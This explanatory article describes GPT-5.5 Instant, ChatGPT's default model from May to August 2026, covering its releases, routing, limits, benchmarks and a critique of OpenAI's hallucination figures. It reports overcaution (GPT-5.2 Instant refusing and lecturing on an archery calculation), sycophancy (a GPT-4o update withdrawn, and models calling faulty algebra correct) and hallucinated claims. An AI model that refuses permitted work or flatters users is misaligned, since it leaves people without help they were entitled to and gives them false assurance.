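# GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model from May to August 2026

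## ChatGPT's default model and the release of 5 May 2026

GPT-5.5 Instant is a language model from OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI made it the default model in ChatGPT for all users, replacing GPT-5.3 Instant. It stayed the default until August 2026, when GPT-5.6 models replaced it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes the model as smarter, clearer and more personalized than its predecessor. OpenAI sold more capable models at the time, but this was the one most people used when they opened ChatGPT.

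### Language models and defaults

A language model is a program that writes by predicting text one fragment at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment, then trains it further to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. To write a reply, the model takes in the conversation so far, picks a likely next fragment, adds it, and repeats. What it has learned is stored as a large set of numbers rather than as entries it can look up, although ChatGPT can also give it web pages or a user's files to work from. OpenAI discloses little about what it trained GPT-5.5 Instant on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists public material from the internet, material from third parties, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

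ChatGPT runs on several OpenAI models. The Instant models are fast, everyday models that do little or no reasoning before they answer, while the Thinking models are slower and reason at length first. The default model answers when the user has not chosen another. OpenAI makes an Instant model the default because such models respond quickly and run efficiently, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out New GPT-5.5 Instant Model and Memory Sources*. ChatGPT could automatically pass a harder question to the Thinking model, but only the paid plans included a menu for picking a model, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

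Many people who could choose a model kept the default. The best evidence dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced a long menu of models with one system that switched automatically between fast and slow answers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave out that week. The share of free users who used a reasoning model (a model of the Thinking kind) on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. So before the change, about 93% of Plus subscribers did not use the stronger models on a given day, though they were paying $20 a month for access to them. Fast Company Middle East took the figures as a sign that many people were not using AI to its fullest extent. Part of the rise presumably came from the automatic switching rather than from users'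 decisions, which also suggests that most people use whatever the company sets for them.

OpenAI called Instant "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people" and argued that small improvements to it therefore make a big difference. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1 billion people a week by August 2026. Small faults in a default model also affect many people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default, because the model had become too agreeable, a problem that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes as "sycophancy". The model can also change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing chats with them automatically continued with newer models.

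### The Instant models before GPT-5.5

OpenAI replaced its Instant model about every two or three months over this period, sometimes faster. GPT-5.1 Instant came out on 12 November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) called it ChatGPT's most used model and described it as warmer, more intelligent and better at following instructions. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for replies of exactly six words. GPT-5 exceeded the limit as soon as the user asked about summer travel, while GPT-5.1 Instant kept to six. GPT-5.1 Instant was also the first Instant model that could decide to reason briefly before answering a harder question, which OpenAI calls adaptive reasoning. It is therefore more accurate to say that these models use "little or no reasoning" than "no reasoning".

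GPT-5.2 Instant followed on 11 December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) mostly covers the slower GPT-5.2 Thinking and its use in professional work. It briefly describes Instant as a "workhorse for everyday work and learning" that is better at factual and how-to questions, technical writing and translation. OpenAI then changed the model twice without renaming it. On 22 January 2026 it made the default personality more conversational, and on 10 February it released a version with a more measured tone that put the important information nearer the top of its answers. Comparisons between GPT-5.2 Instant and later models therefore need to specify which version they use.

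OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, the model that GPT-5.5 Instant would replace, on 3 March 2026. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant had annoyed people by sometimes refusing questions it could have answered safely, or by lecturing them before answering. OpenAI's example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long account of the help it could not give, on the grounds that accurate calculations might make a weapon more effective. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the bow's draw weight and the arrow's mass, and worked through a sample calculation for an arrow leaving the bow at 300 feet per second.

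Tone was another complaint. OpenAI conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and tended to assume things about the user's feelings. When asked why someone could not find love in San Francisco, the model began by assuring the person that they were not broken. OpenAI cut back on such phrases, and on 16 March it released a further update to GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser lines beginning "If you want…" at the end of answers. It also acknowledged that replies in some languages, including Japanese and Korean, could still sound stilted.

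OpenAI also promised that the March release would give better answers from the web and hallucinate less. A hallucination, or hallucinated claim, is a false statement that a model's answer presents as fact. One of OpenAI's own examples contains a clear case, in which a user asked for the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season. GPT-5.2 Instant gave Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was real but belonged to the previous off-season. The reply then spent several sections on what the deal meant for the sport's finances, with no hint that it had the wrong contract. GPT-5.3 Instant gave Kyle Tucker's four-year, $240 million contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers, which OpenAI treated as the right answer. OpenAI used the pair to illustrate better handling of web results. It called the Soto reply stale, which understates the error because the question specified the year.

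OpenAI measured the change in two internal tests. On questions in higher-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, GPT-5.3 Instant's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than that of earlier models when it could search the web and 19.7% lower when it could not. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. Both reductions were larger with search, so some of the improvement seems to have come from better use of sources.

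### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant

The version numbers after March are confusing, because OpenAI stopped releasing its fast and slow models together.

| Version | Instant model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3 | 3 March 2026 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 5 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 May 2026 | 23 April 2026 |

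GPT-5.4 Thinking came out two days after GPT-5.3 Instant. There was no GPT-5.4 Instant, so OpenAI's comparisons for GPT-5.5 Instant use GPT-5.3 Instant as the baseline.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, twelve days before GPT-5.5 Instant. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) presents it as a tool for professional work, including writing and debugging code, researching online, analysing data, making documents and spreadsheets, and operating software until a task is finished. On GDPval, a test built from work tasks in 44 occupations, it matched or beat human professionals 84.9% of the time. In ChatGPT, OpenAI released it only to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. According to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*, OpenAI had aimed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at programmers and power users, while everyone else continued to use GPT-5.3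 Instant.

Someone on the free plan who read about GPT-5.5 in April and then found "GPT-5.5 Instant" in ChatGPT in May was using a different model from the one in the news. In the system card for the Instant model, OpenAI calls the April model "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to distinguish the two. The models differ in capability as well as speed. GPT-5.5 Instant scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on cybersecurity tests even when OpenAI ran it at the highest reasoning setting, far above the low setting used in ChatGPT, so the scores from the April launch are not evidence of how the default model performs.

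### What OpenAI announced on 5 May

OpenAI's announcement used "smarter" to cover several improvements, starting with factual accuracy. OpenAI reported that, in internal tests, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on a set of especially difficult conversations in which users had reported factual mistakes. OpenAI also said the model was better at analysing images, answering science and mathematics questions, and judging when a web search would improve an answer.

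Scores on public tests support the claim about science and mathematics. Quartz (2026) reported that the new model scored 81.2 on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 65.4 for GPT-5.3 Instant. On MMMU-Pro, which mixes images and text, the new model scored 76 and the older one 69.2. Neowin also reported a score of 85.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Quartz says the AIME problems were from the 2025 contest, while Neowin says 2026. The difference matters a little because older problems are more likely to have been in the model's training data.

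These were large gains for an Instant model, but it still trailed the slower models of the previous winter, so users of the default model were trading some ability for speed. In December 2025 OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on the 2025 AIME, 79.5% on MMMU-Pro and 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a hard version of the science test. The test versions may not match exactly, and GPT-5.2 Thinking ran at OpenAI's maximum reasoning setting.

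OpenAI described the "clearer" answers as "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance", with lighter formatting and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and gratuitous emojis. It said the model kept its warmth. "More personalized" meant that the model made better use of past chats, uploaded files and, for users who had connected it, Gmail. OpenAI also introduced memory sources, a display that shows some of the saved memories and past chats behind an answer and lets the user correct or delete them. The stronger personalization went first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, so for most people the release of 5 May was at first a change in accuracy and style.

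On the day of the release, Axios objected in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* that when a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, its users may trust it more and check it less, so the remaining mistakes can do more damage. OpenAI's accuracy tests don't show whether this happened, because they measured only the model's answers and not how people behaved.

OpenAI also published a system card the same day, which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. It gives scores for how often the model's output breaks OpenAI's content policy, how well the model resists people's attempts to talk it past its limits, how it handles health questions, how often it makes false claims, and whether it responds differently to men's and women's names. It also includes an assessment of whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. The announcement compares old and new answers in examples that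 OpenAI chose to favour the new model, while the system card includes tests on which GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant.

OpenAI built several of the test sets in the GPT-5.5 Instant system card from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It tested for forbidden content on the model alone, without ChatGPT's further safeguards. System cards also describe tests run offline unless they state otherwise, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the equivalent document for the April model. These error rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user meets a false claim. They are more useful for comparing two models on the same hard prompts, although OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest version of each older model, and these may differ slightly from the scores of the version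 it first released.

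## How the model answers: brief reasoning, web search and switching to a slower model

In May 2026, if a ChatGPT user did not choose a model, their question went to GPT-5.5 Instant. The model could start answering almost immediately, reason briefly first, or search the web. ChatGPT could also pass the question to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The user did not have to make these decisions and could not always see which ones ChatGPT had made.

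### Reasoning before the answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. It therefore tends to do better on a hard question if it first writes out intermediate steps, because each step adds computation and later steps can build on earlier ones. AI companies call this preliminary text "reasoning". It makes the user wait longer for the answer.

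OpenAI uses a setting called reasoning effort, which runs from low to "xhigh", to control how much a model reasons. It deploys GPT-5.5 Instant at low effort, but the system card does not specify how much reasoning that allows or how often the model skips reasoning altogether.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, lists the model as a reasoning model on its page *GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026)* and describes it as using "extended thinking or chain-of-thought reasoning". The label is correct in that the model can reason before it answers, but "extended" is a poor description of the low reasoning setting that ChatGPT users got.

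### When the model searches the web

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the developer page for the current Instant model, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, so GPT-5.5 Instant's knowledge was eight months out of date when it was released. The baseball question that OpenAI used in March was about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 off-season, which fell entirely within those eight months. GPT-5.5 Instant would have had to search to answer it correctly.

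To search, a model writes a request in a fixed format. ChatGPT runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model then continues writing. The decision to search is therefore also a prediction by the model, and it can be wrong. If the model skips a search it needs, it may present an outdated answer as current. An unnecessary search makes the user wait and may bring in a bad web page on a subject the model already knew well.

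OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at deciding when to search, but gave no score for this. The test results in the announcement cover images, mathematics and science. The claim is plausible, but users asking about recent events had good reason to request a search explicitly.

### When ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.5 Thinking

ChatGPT could switch models automatically from the first week, according to Thurrott. OpenAI's help page says it does so only for "more complex tasks" but does not explain how ChatGPT identifies them.

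ChatGPT did not always show that it had switched models. When a user selected Thinking by hand, ChatGPT displayed a trace of the reasoning, even if it was short. When ChatGPT switched on its own and the reasoning was brief, it might show no trace. Someone judging the default model by typing questions into ChatGPT could therefore mistake answers from the stronger GPT-5.5 Thinking for answers from GPT-5.5 Instant.

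Users could turn off automatic switching under "Configure" in the model menu, or choose Thinking themselves. On the web, Plus and Business users who chose Thinking could pick between two thinking times, Standard and Extended, and Pro users also had a shorter and a longer option. GPT-5.5 Thinking sometimes began with a short outline of its plan, and the user could redirect it before it finished.

Messages sent after a user manually chose Thinking counted toward a limit, which was 10 messages every five hours on the cheaper Go plan. Automatic switches to Thinking did not count. Choosing Thinking manually also gave the user a much larger context window, which an automatic switch did not, and access to Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for longer documents and code. GPT-5.5 Instant could use ChatGPT's other tools, including data analysis and image generation.

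### Message limits and context windows

The table gives the limits listed on OpenAI's help page in mid-June 2026, about six weeks after the release. The limits in May may have been slightly different.

| Plan | Messages with GPT-5.5 | Context window, Instant | Context window, Thinking chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Varies, within a 5-hour window | 16K | None listed |
| Go | 160 every 3 hours | None listed | 256K |
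| Plus | 160 every 3 hours | 32K | 256K |
| Business | No number listed | 32K | 256K |
| Pro | Separate allowances for some models | 128K | 400K |
| Enterprise | No number listed | 128K | 256K |

The limit for Plus and Go users was equivalent to about one message every 67 seconds for three hours, which few people would reach in ordinary conversation. Those who reached it got a "mini" version of the model until the limit reset. For free users, OpenAI varied the allowance with factors such as the market, the load on its systems and the person's usage.

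A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the conversation so far, any text from files and web pages, and the reply. Developers measure it in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and "16K" means about 16,000 of them. Artificial Analysis equates 400,000 tokens with about 600 A4 pages in 12-point type. At that rate, the free window holds about 24 pages, the Plus window 48 and the Pro window 192. A free user who asked about a 40-page tenancy agreement might therefore get an answer based on only part of it.

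The context window sizes for Thinking include space for the model's output. On most paid plans, 128,000 of the 256,000 tokens are for input. This is still four times the whole Instant window on Plus, so a Plus subscriber with a long report to discuss had a practical reason to select Thinking even for an easy question.

OpenAI set these limits for ChatGPT well below what the model could handle. The developer page *Chat Latest* lists a context window of 400,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. Another version of the page, *chat-latest*, lists a window of 128,000 and a maximum output of 16,384. Artificial Analysis also gives a window of 400,000 for the May model, so the larger figure is more likely to be correct. Even a window of 128,000 is eight times what free users of ChatGPT got.

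### What OpenAI disclosed about training

OpenAI describes the training in one paragraph of the system card. It lists the broad sources of the data and says it used filters to improve quality and reduce personal information, and safety classifiers (programs that sort text or images by risk) to help keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. It does not say how much data it used or what share came from each source.

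OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size either, according to Artificial Analysis. Size means the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with more parameters can generally hold more knowledge but costs more to run.

The relation between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 is also unclear. Quartz called Instant "a lighter version" of the April model, which is a reasonable guess from the names and speeds. The GPT-5.5 system card states that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computation in parallel (OpenAI, 2026), but the Instant card contains no comparable statement about Instant.

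OpenAI's cybersecurity tests provide some evidence that Instant is not just GPT-5.5 with less time to think, because raising its reasoning effort to xhigh did not close the gap between the two. Instant may be a smaller model, or it may share a starting point with GPT-5.5 and have had different training afterwards. OpenAI charged developers $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output, which is expensive for a "lighter" model; the medians that Artificial Analysis uses for comparison are $2 and $10. But companies do not set prices by size alone, so the price doesn't show which explanation is right.

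### Scores in mathematics, science and image tests

OpenAI released five test scores with the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* lists them all. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows how far the error rate fell.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 65.4% correct | 81.2% correct | 46% |
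| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 78.5% correct | 85.6% correct | 33% |
| CharXiv | Reasoning about scientific charts | 75.0% correct | 81.6% correct | 26% |
| MMMU-Pro | Expert questions with images | 69.2% correct | 76.0% correct | 22% |
| OmniDocBench | Extracting the contents of documents | 14.6% error | 12.5% error | 14% |

GPT-5.5 Instant's error rate on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 18.8%, down from 34.6%. Each paper has 15 problems, so that means about three wrong answers on a typical paper instead of five. Guessing is almost useless because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

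This gain is less impressive than it looks because the test was small and its problems were old. Even if OpenAI used both of the year's papers, which have 30 problems in total, the improvement amounts to about five more correct answers. The Decoder and Quartz both give the year as 2025. Students sat those papers in February, six months before GPT-5.5 Instant's knowledge cutoff, so the problems and solutions were online early enough to enter its training data. If GPT-5.3 Instant had the same advantage, the comparison between the two models is still fair, but 81.2% may overstate how well GPT-5.5 Instant would do on new problems.

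GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for an intelligent outsider even with a search engine. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026)* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI models, supports OpenAI's result. It gives 84.6% on the harder GPQA Diamond, one percentage point below OpenAI's own score, and appears to take its figure from Artificial Analysis.

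MMMU-Pro has university-level questions about diagrams, photographs, tables and other images, in subjects from art to engineering. It is stricter than an earlier version, MMMU, because it leaves out questions that a model could answer without seeing the image and offers as many as ten answer options. GPT-5.5 Instant got almost a quarter of the questions wrong, so someone who photographs a wiring diagram or a medical chart should be more cautious than the mathematics score alone would suggest.

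Leading models already scored close to the maximum on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond before GPT-5.5 Instant appeared, as GPT-5.2 Thinking did in December 2025. In late 2026 the two tests are still useful for comparing fast models like these, but they barely distinguish the best models. MMMU-Pro left more room for improvement, since even GPT-5.2 Thinking scored only 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant.

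### OpenAI's algebra example

The announcement includes a problem that shows how the model works through a mistake. A user uploaded a photo of some handwritten algebra and asked, "look okay?" The equation was

√(x + 7) = x − 1

The usual method is to square both sides, which gives x + 7 = x² − 2x + 1, and then to collect everything on one side:

x² − 3x − 6 = 0

The user had written x² − x − 6 = 0 instead, apparently by adding x where they should have subtracted it. The wrong equation factors into (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so it did not look wrong. The user rejected x = −2 because it makes the right side of the original equation negative, and a square root cannot be negative. That left x = 3. Substituting 3 into the original equation reveals the error, because the left side is √10, about 3.16, and the right side is 2.

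GPT-5.3 Instant first called the user's work "clean and correct". It then substituted x = 3, found that the two sides did not match, and wrote "Oops". The mismatch could have meant either that the user's algebra was wrong or that the equation had no solution. The model wrote that the algebra was fine, tested x = −2, which also failed, and concluded that the equation had no real solution.

The model's reasoning would have been valid with the right quadratic. Squaring an equation can add false solutions but can't remove true ones, so if every solution of the squared equation fails in the original, the original has none. But the original equation does have a solution between x = 1 and x = 9, because its left side is larger than its right at x = 1 (about 2.83 against 0) and smaller at x = 9 (4 against 8).

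GPT-5.5 Instant made the same false start. It told the user that the work was correct, praised the expansion and the factoring, and suggested one "tiny improvement" in wording. Then it substituted x = 3, wrote that √10 = 2, and broke off with "wait, actually this reveals a mistake". This time it went back to the algebra, found the wrong quadratic and solved the right one with the quadratic formula:

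x = (3 ± √33) / 2

The two roots are about 4.37 and −1.37. Only the first is at least 1, as the right side of the original equation requires, so the answer is (3 + √33)/2. Both sides then equal about 3.37.

OpenAI called the second reply stronger because the model "recovers from its initial mistake", and that is a fair judgement. Both models ran the same check and got the same warning, but only GPT-5.5 Instant traced it to the faulty line. This is only one pair of answers, selected by OpenAI, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

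The example also shows the drawback of reasoning so little before answering. A model writes from start to finish and can't delete what the user has already seen. Both replies gave a verdict before checking it. A model that reasoned for longer would normally have substituted x = 3 before starting its answer, and the user would have seen only the corrected version. GPT-5.5 Instant never withdrew its opening "Yes", and a student who stopped reading there would have handed in x = 3.

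## How OpenAI measured the 52.5% fall in hallucinated claims

The 52.5% figure comes from an automatic test that OpenAI ran on its own models. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant answered a set of prompts, and another language model with web access checked their answers for false statements.

### The three sets of prompts

OpenAI describes three sets of prompts in the system card. The announcement gives a percentage for only two of them.

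| Set | What it contains | Announced fall in false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | Prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts | None given |
| User-flagged | Conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors | 37.3% |
| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | 52.5% |

OpenAI calls the factuality-heavy set its primary one, and it is the closest of the three to ordinary factual questions. The system card reports significant improvements on all three sets. The largest was on the high-stakes prompts, and OpenAI took its headline 52.5% figure from that set.

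The user-flagged set has its own bias, because people can report only the errors they notice. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about a deadline in housing law may never discover that the answer was wrong. The set therefore probably contains too few of the mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

The high-stakes set covers the subjects where an unnoticed mistake can do the most harm. OpenAI does not say how it judged which prompts were difficult, or how many came from each of the three fields. If the model had improved a lot in medicine and barely in law, the combined figure would not show it.

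### From an answer to an error rate

The two models first answered the prompts. OpenAI does not specify whether they could search the web. This matters because GPT-5.3 Instant's gains in OpenAI's March figures were larger with search than without. OpenAI let the models browse in a similar test of GPT-5 in August 2025, so it may have done the same in May 2026.

Next, a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, looks for factual errors. OpenAI has not named the grader it used in May, and the system card does not include the grader's instructions. The best guide is the GPT-5 system card, which includes the instructions for a related test on public prompts. That test used OpenAI's o3 model as the grader and had two steps.

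1. The grader lists every relevant factual claim in the answer as a separate sentence. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims: that he is an American politician, that he is an attorney, that he was the 44th president, that he served from 2009 to 2017, that he is a Democrat, and that he was the first African American president. The grader lists a repeated claim only once and ignores statements in fiction or poetry.
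2. The grader takes the claims in groups of ten, runs up to three web searches for each claim, and marks it true, false or unsure. If the grader has reworded a sentence badly, so that the evidence contradicts the listed claim but not the original answer, it should not count an error.

For the May test, OpenAI calculated two rates from the grader's findings:

claim error rate = false claims ÷ all factual claims

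response error rate = answers with at least one false claim ÷ all answers

If the Obama answer had given 2016 as the end of his presidency, one of its six claims would be false. Its claim error rate would be about 17%, and the whole answer would count as containing an error.

As OpenAI describes them, neither rate accounts for how serious an error is. In the 2025 test, the grader separated major errors from minor ones, and the response error rate counted only the major ones. The distinction had a large effect on the results. The fast GPT-5 model had a claim error rate 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but gave 44% fewer answers with a major error. In the May 2026 system card, OpenAI refers only to "a factual error", so a wrong date for a court ruling and a wrong dose of a drug may count equally.

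OpenAI's measure is also broader than some researchers' definition of hallucination. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long conversations, treats outdated information and faulty reasoning as separate from hallucination. It counts a claim as hallucinated when its cited source does not support it. OpenAI's method counts an outdated statement as false, but it might pass a true statement whose cited source does not support it. Hallucination rates from the two tests are therefore not comparable.

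### Relative and absolute falls

The 52.5% fall is a relative reduction, a share of the starting rate. You can't calculate from it alone how common false claims were before or after. OpenAI's announcement gives no absolute rates, and the system card shows them only in a chart image, with no values in the text, so the examples below use invented numbers.

The 52.5% fall is relative, so the absolute reduction depends on how often GPT-5.3 Instant made false claims. If 8% of its claims were false, the rate would fall to 3.8%, or about one fewer false claim in every 24 claims. If 1% were false, the rate would fall to about 0.5%, or about one fewer in every 190.

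A 52.5% fall in errors raises accuracy by a much smaller percentage when the starting error rate is low. In the example with a starting rate of 8%, the share of correct claims rises from 92% to 96.2%, an increase of less than 5%.

The decimal place in "52.5%" may also suggest more precision than the test had. The text of the system card does not give the number of prompts or claims. If each model had made 1,000 claims, with 80 false for one model and 38 for the other, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would be about 31% to 67%. With 10,000 claims each and the same error rates, it would narrow to about 47% to 58%. Both ranges assume that errors occur independently, and would be wider if false claims tended to appear together in the same answers.

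### Why fewer answers become error-free

The claim error rate matters most to a user who copies one fact from an answer, but someone who relies on the whole answer needs the response error rate, which can fall much less.

The relation between the two is simple if every claim has the same chance, *p*, of being false and errors are independent. The chance that one claim is true is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* claims in an answer are true is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

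response error rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an answer has 20 claims and the claim error rate is 8%, the chance that it contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. At a claim error rate of 3.8%, the average number of false claims per answer would fall from 1.6 to 0.76, but about 54% of answers (1 − 0.962²⁰) would still contain at least one.

The table repeats the calculation, again with invented claim error rates, for answers of different lengths.

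| Claims per answer | Answers with an error, at 8% | Answers with an error, at 3.8% | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3.8% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| 20 | 81% | 54% | 34% |
| 50 | 98% | 86% | 13% |

Assuming that errors are independent makes these response error rates too high, because one mistake often leads to others, as in GPT-5.2 Instant's long reply about the wrong baseball contract. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 20 claims each, and 160 of the 2,000 claims are false, a claim error rate of 8%. If ten answers contained 16 false claims each, only 10% of the answers would have an error, compared with the 81% that the formula gives. Real answers probably fall between these extremes.

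In an earlier test of the slower GPT-5.5, on conversations that users had flagged for errors, OpenAI found that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than those of GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributed the gap between the two rates to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

Claims can be 23% more likely to be correct only if no more than about 81% were correct to begin with, since a 23% increase from any higher share would exceed 100%. OpenAI was probably using the phrase loosely to mean that the claim error rate fell by 23%. In that case, a modest increase in answer length is enough to explain the result. For example, if the claim error rate fell from 10% to 7.7% while the average answer grew from 20 claims to 24, the formula gives response error rates of about 88% and 85%, a relative fall of 3%.

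The GPT-5.5 Instant announcement gives only claim-level figures, so it does not show how many more answers became free of errors. OpenAI's 62% and 68% figures for the GPT-5.6 models, given in August, are based on the number of answers with at least one error, so they cannot be compared directly with the 52.5%.

### "Fewer claims" or a lower rate

OpenAI wrote that the new model "produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims", and Axios repeated the phrase. Taken literally, it refers to the number of hallucinated claims, which a model can reduce just by writing less.

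Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant made 1,000 claims in answering a set of prompts, and 80 were false. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant answered the same prompts more briefly, making 700 claims, of which 38 were false. The newer model would have made 52.5% fewer false claims, but its error rate would be only 32% lower, at 5.4% of claims instead of 8%. The rest of the reduction would come from making fewer claims overall.

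OpenAI was probably comparing rates. The system card reports "the percentage of claims across responses" that contain an error, and the GPT-5 system card likewise defines the hallucination rate as a percentage of factual claims. Neither document confirms that the 52.5% is the change in that percentage, but if it is, shorter answers would not automatically improve the figure.

Answer lengths on another test suggest that brevity is also unlikely to explain the fall, at least for medicine. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, GPT-5.5 Instant's responses averaged 1,922 characters, 11% more than GPT-5.3 Instant's. On the version for clinicians, they were 21% longer. OpenAI described the new model as more concise, but it wrote more on both of these tests, whose prompts differ from the high-stakes set. If answers to the medical prompts in the high-stakes set also grew, a 52.5%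 fall in the rate would mean a smaller fall in the number of false claims.

A model can still improve its claim error rate by leaving out details that are easy to get wrong, such as a drug dose or a filing deadline, and keeping general statements that are nearly always right. An answer that only advised the user to see a lawyer would contain no false claims but would be of little use. Fan and colleagues point to this weakness in tests that measure accuracy without checking how much of the necessary information an answer includes. Their own test partly compensates by taking five claims from each answer where possible. OpenAI does not describe any such adjustment.

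### The effect of choosing difficult prompts

OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it chose prompts that were especially likely to provoke mistakes. This was a good choice because a test on hard prompts can detect an improvement with fewer answers. If a model gets 99 claims in 100 right on ordinary prompts, a test using those prompts needs a great many answers to detect an improvement.

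Error rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a public test that mostly asks about well-documented topics, even without web search. On their own test, which uses specialised questions about law, research, medicine and programming, GPT-5's reasoning version averaged 64.8% without search. Part of the gap comes from their stricter rule about citations. Neither figure alone is enough to estimate the model's everyday error rate.

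The relative fall may not apply to ordinary use either. A new model might halve its errors on difficult questions about drug interactions but barely improve on simple questions, which the old model already answered well, or it might improve more on the simple ones. OpenAI's percentages for the high-stakes and user-flagged sets do not measure the change in ordinary use. A figure for the factuality-heavy set would have been more informative, although that set leaves out conversations that do not depend much on facts.

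Selecting prompts that earlier models got wrong can also make a new model look better than it is. For example, two equally good models might each fail 10 out of 100 prompts, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the 10 prompts that the old model failed, the new model will fail about one of them, and the test will show a 90% improvement. Having the old model answer the prompts again would reduce the bias, because some of its failures would have been due to chance, but the set would still include the prompts it consistently fails.

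This problem applies most clearly to the user-flagged set, which OpenAI built from conversations with "prior models" that it does not name. If many came from GPT-5.3 Instant, the 37.3% figure probably overstates the improvement. If they came from older models, the comparison is fairer, since neither GPT-5.3 Instant nor GPT-5.5 Instant made the original mistakes.

Reusing a test can also make scores on it improve faster than answers to questions outside it, because developers who watch the same scores from one model to the next tend to favour changes that raise them. OpenAI describes these evaluations as a research signal over time, and in August it used the same three sets to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its replacements, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the new models. There is no direct evidence that scores on these sets improved faster for this reason.

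### How well model graders agree with people

The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant does not report how often its grader missed false claims or marked true ones as false. For the GPT-5 release in August 2025, OpenAI checked a similar grader by having people independently judge claims it had extracted. Their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time.

OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since a model can run several searches for every claim without tiring. But OpenAI was judging its own grader, and it did not publish how many disagreements it decided in favor of the grader and how many in favor of the people.

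An agreement rate of 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If 8 claims in 100 were false, a useless grader that marked every claim true would agree with a perfect checker 92% of the time. A grader with 75% agreement would disagree on 25 claims, about three times the number that were false. OpenAI does not explain how it selected the claims for its check. The 75% would be less worrying if the sample included an unusually large number of doubtful claims.

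Researchers outside OpenAI have run similar checks on other graders.

| Check | What the grader judged | Grader and people agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claims extracted from models' answers | 75% | Not given |
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) | 200 claims from FActScore, a test built on biographies | 76.5% and 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether cited research supported about 120 claims | 84.9% | 92.5% |

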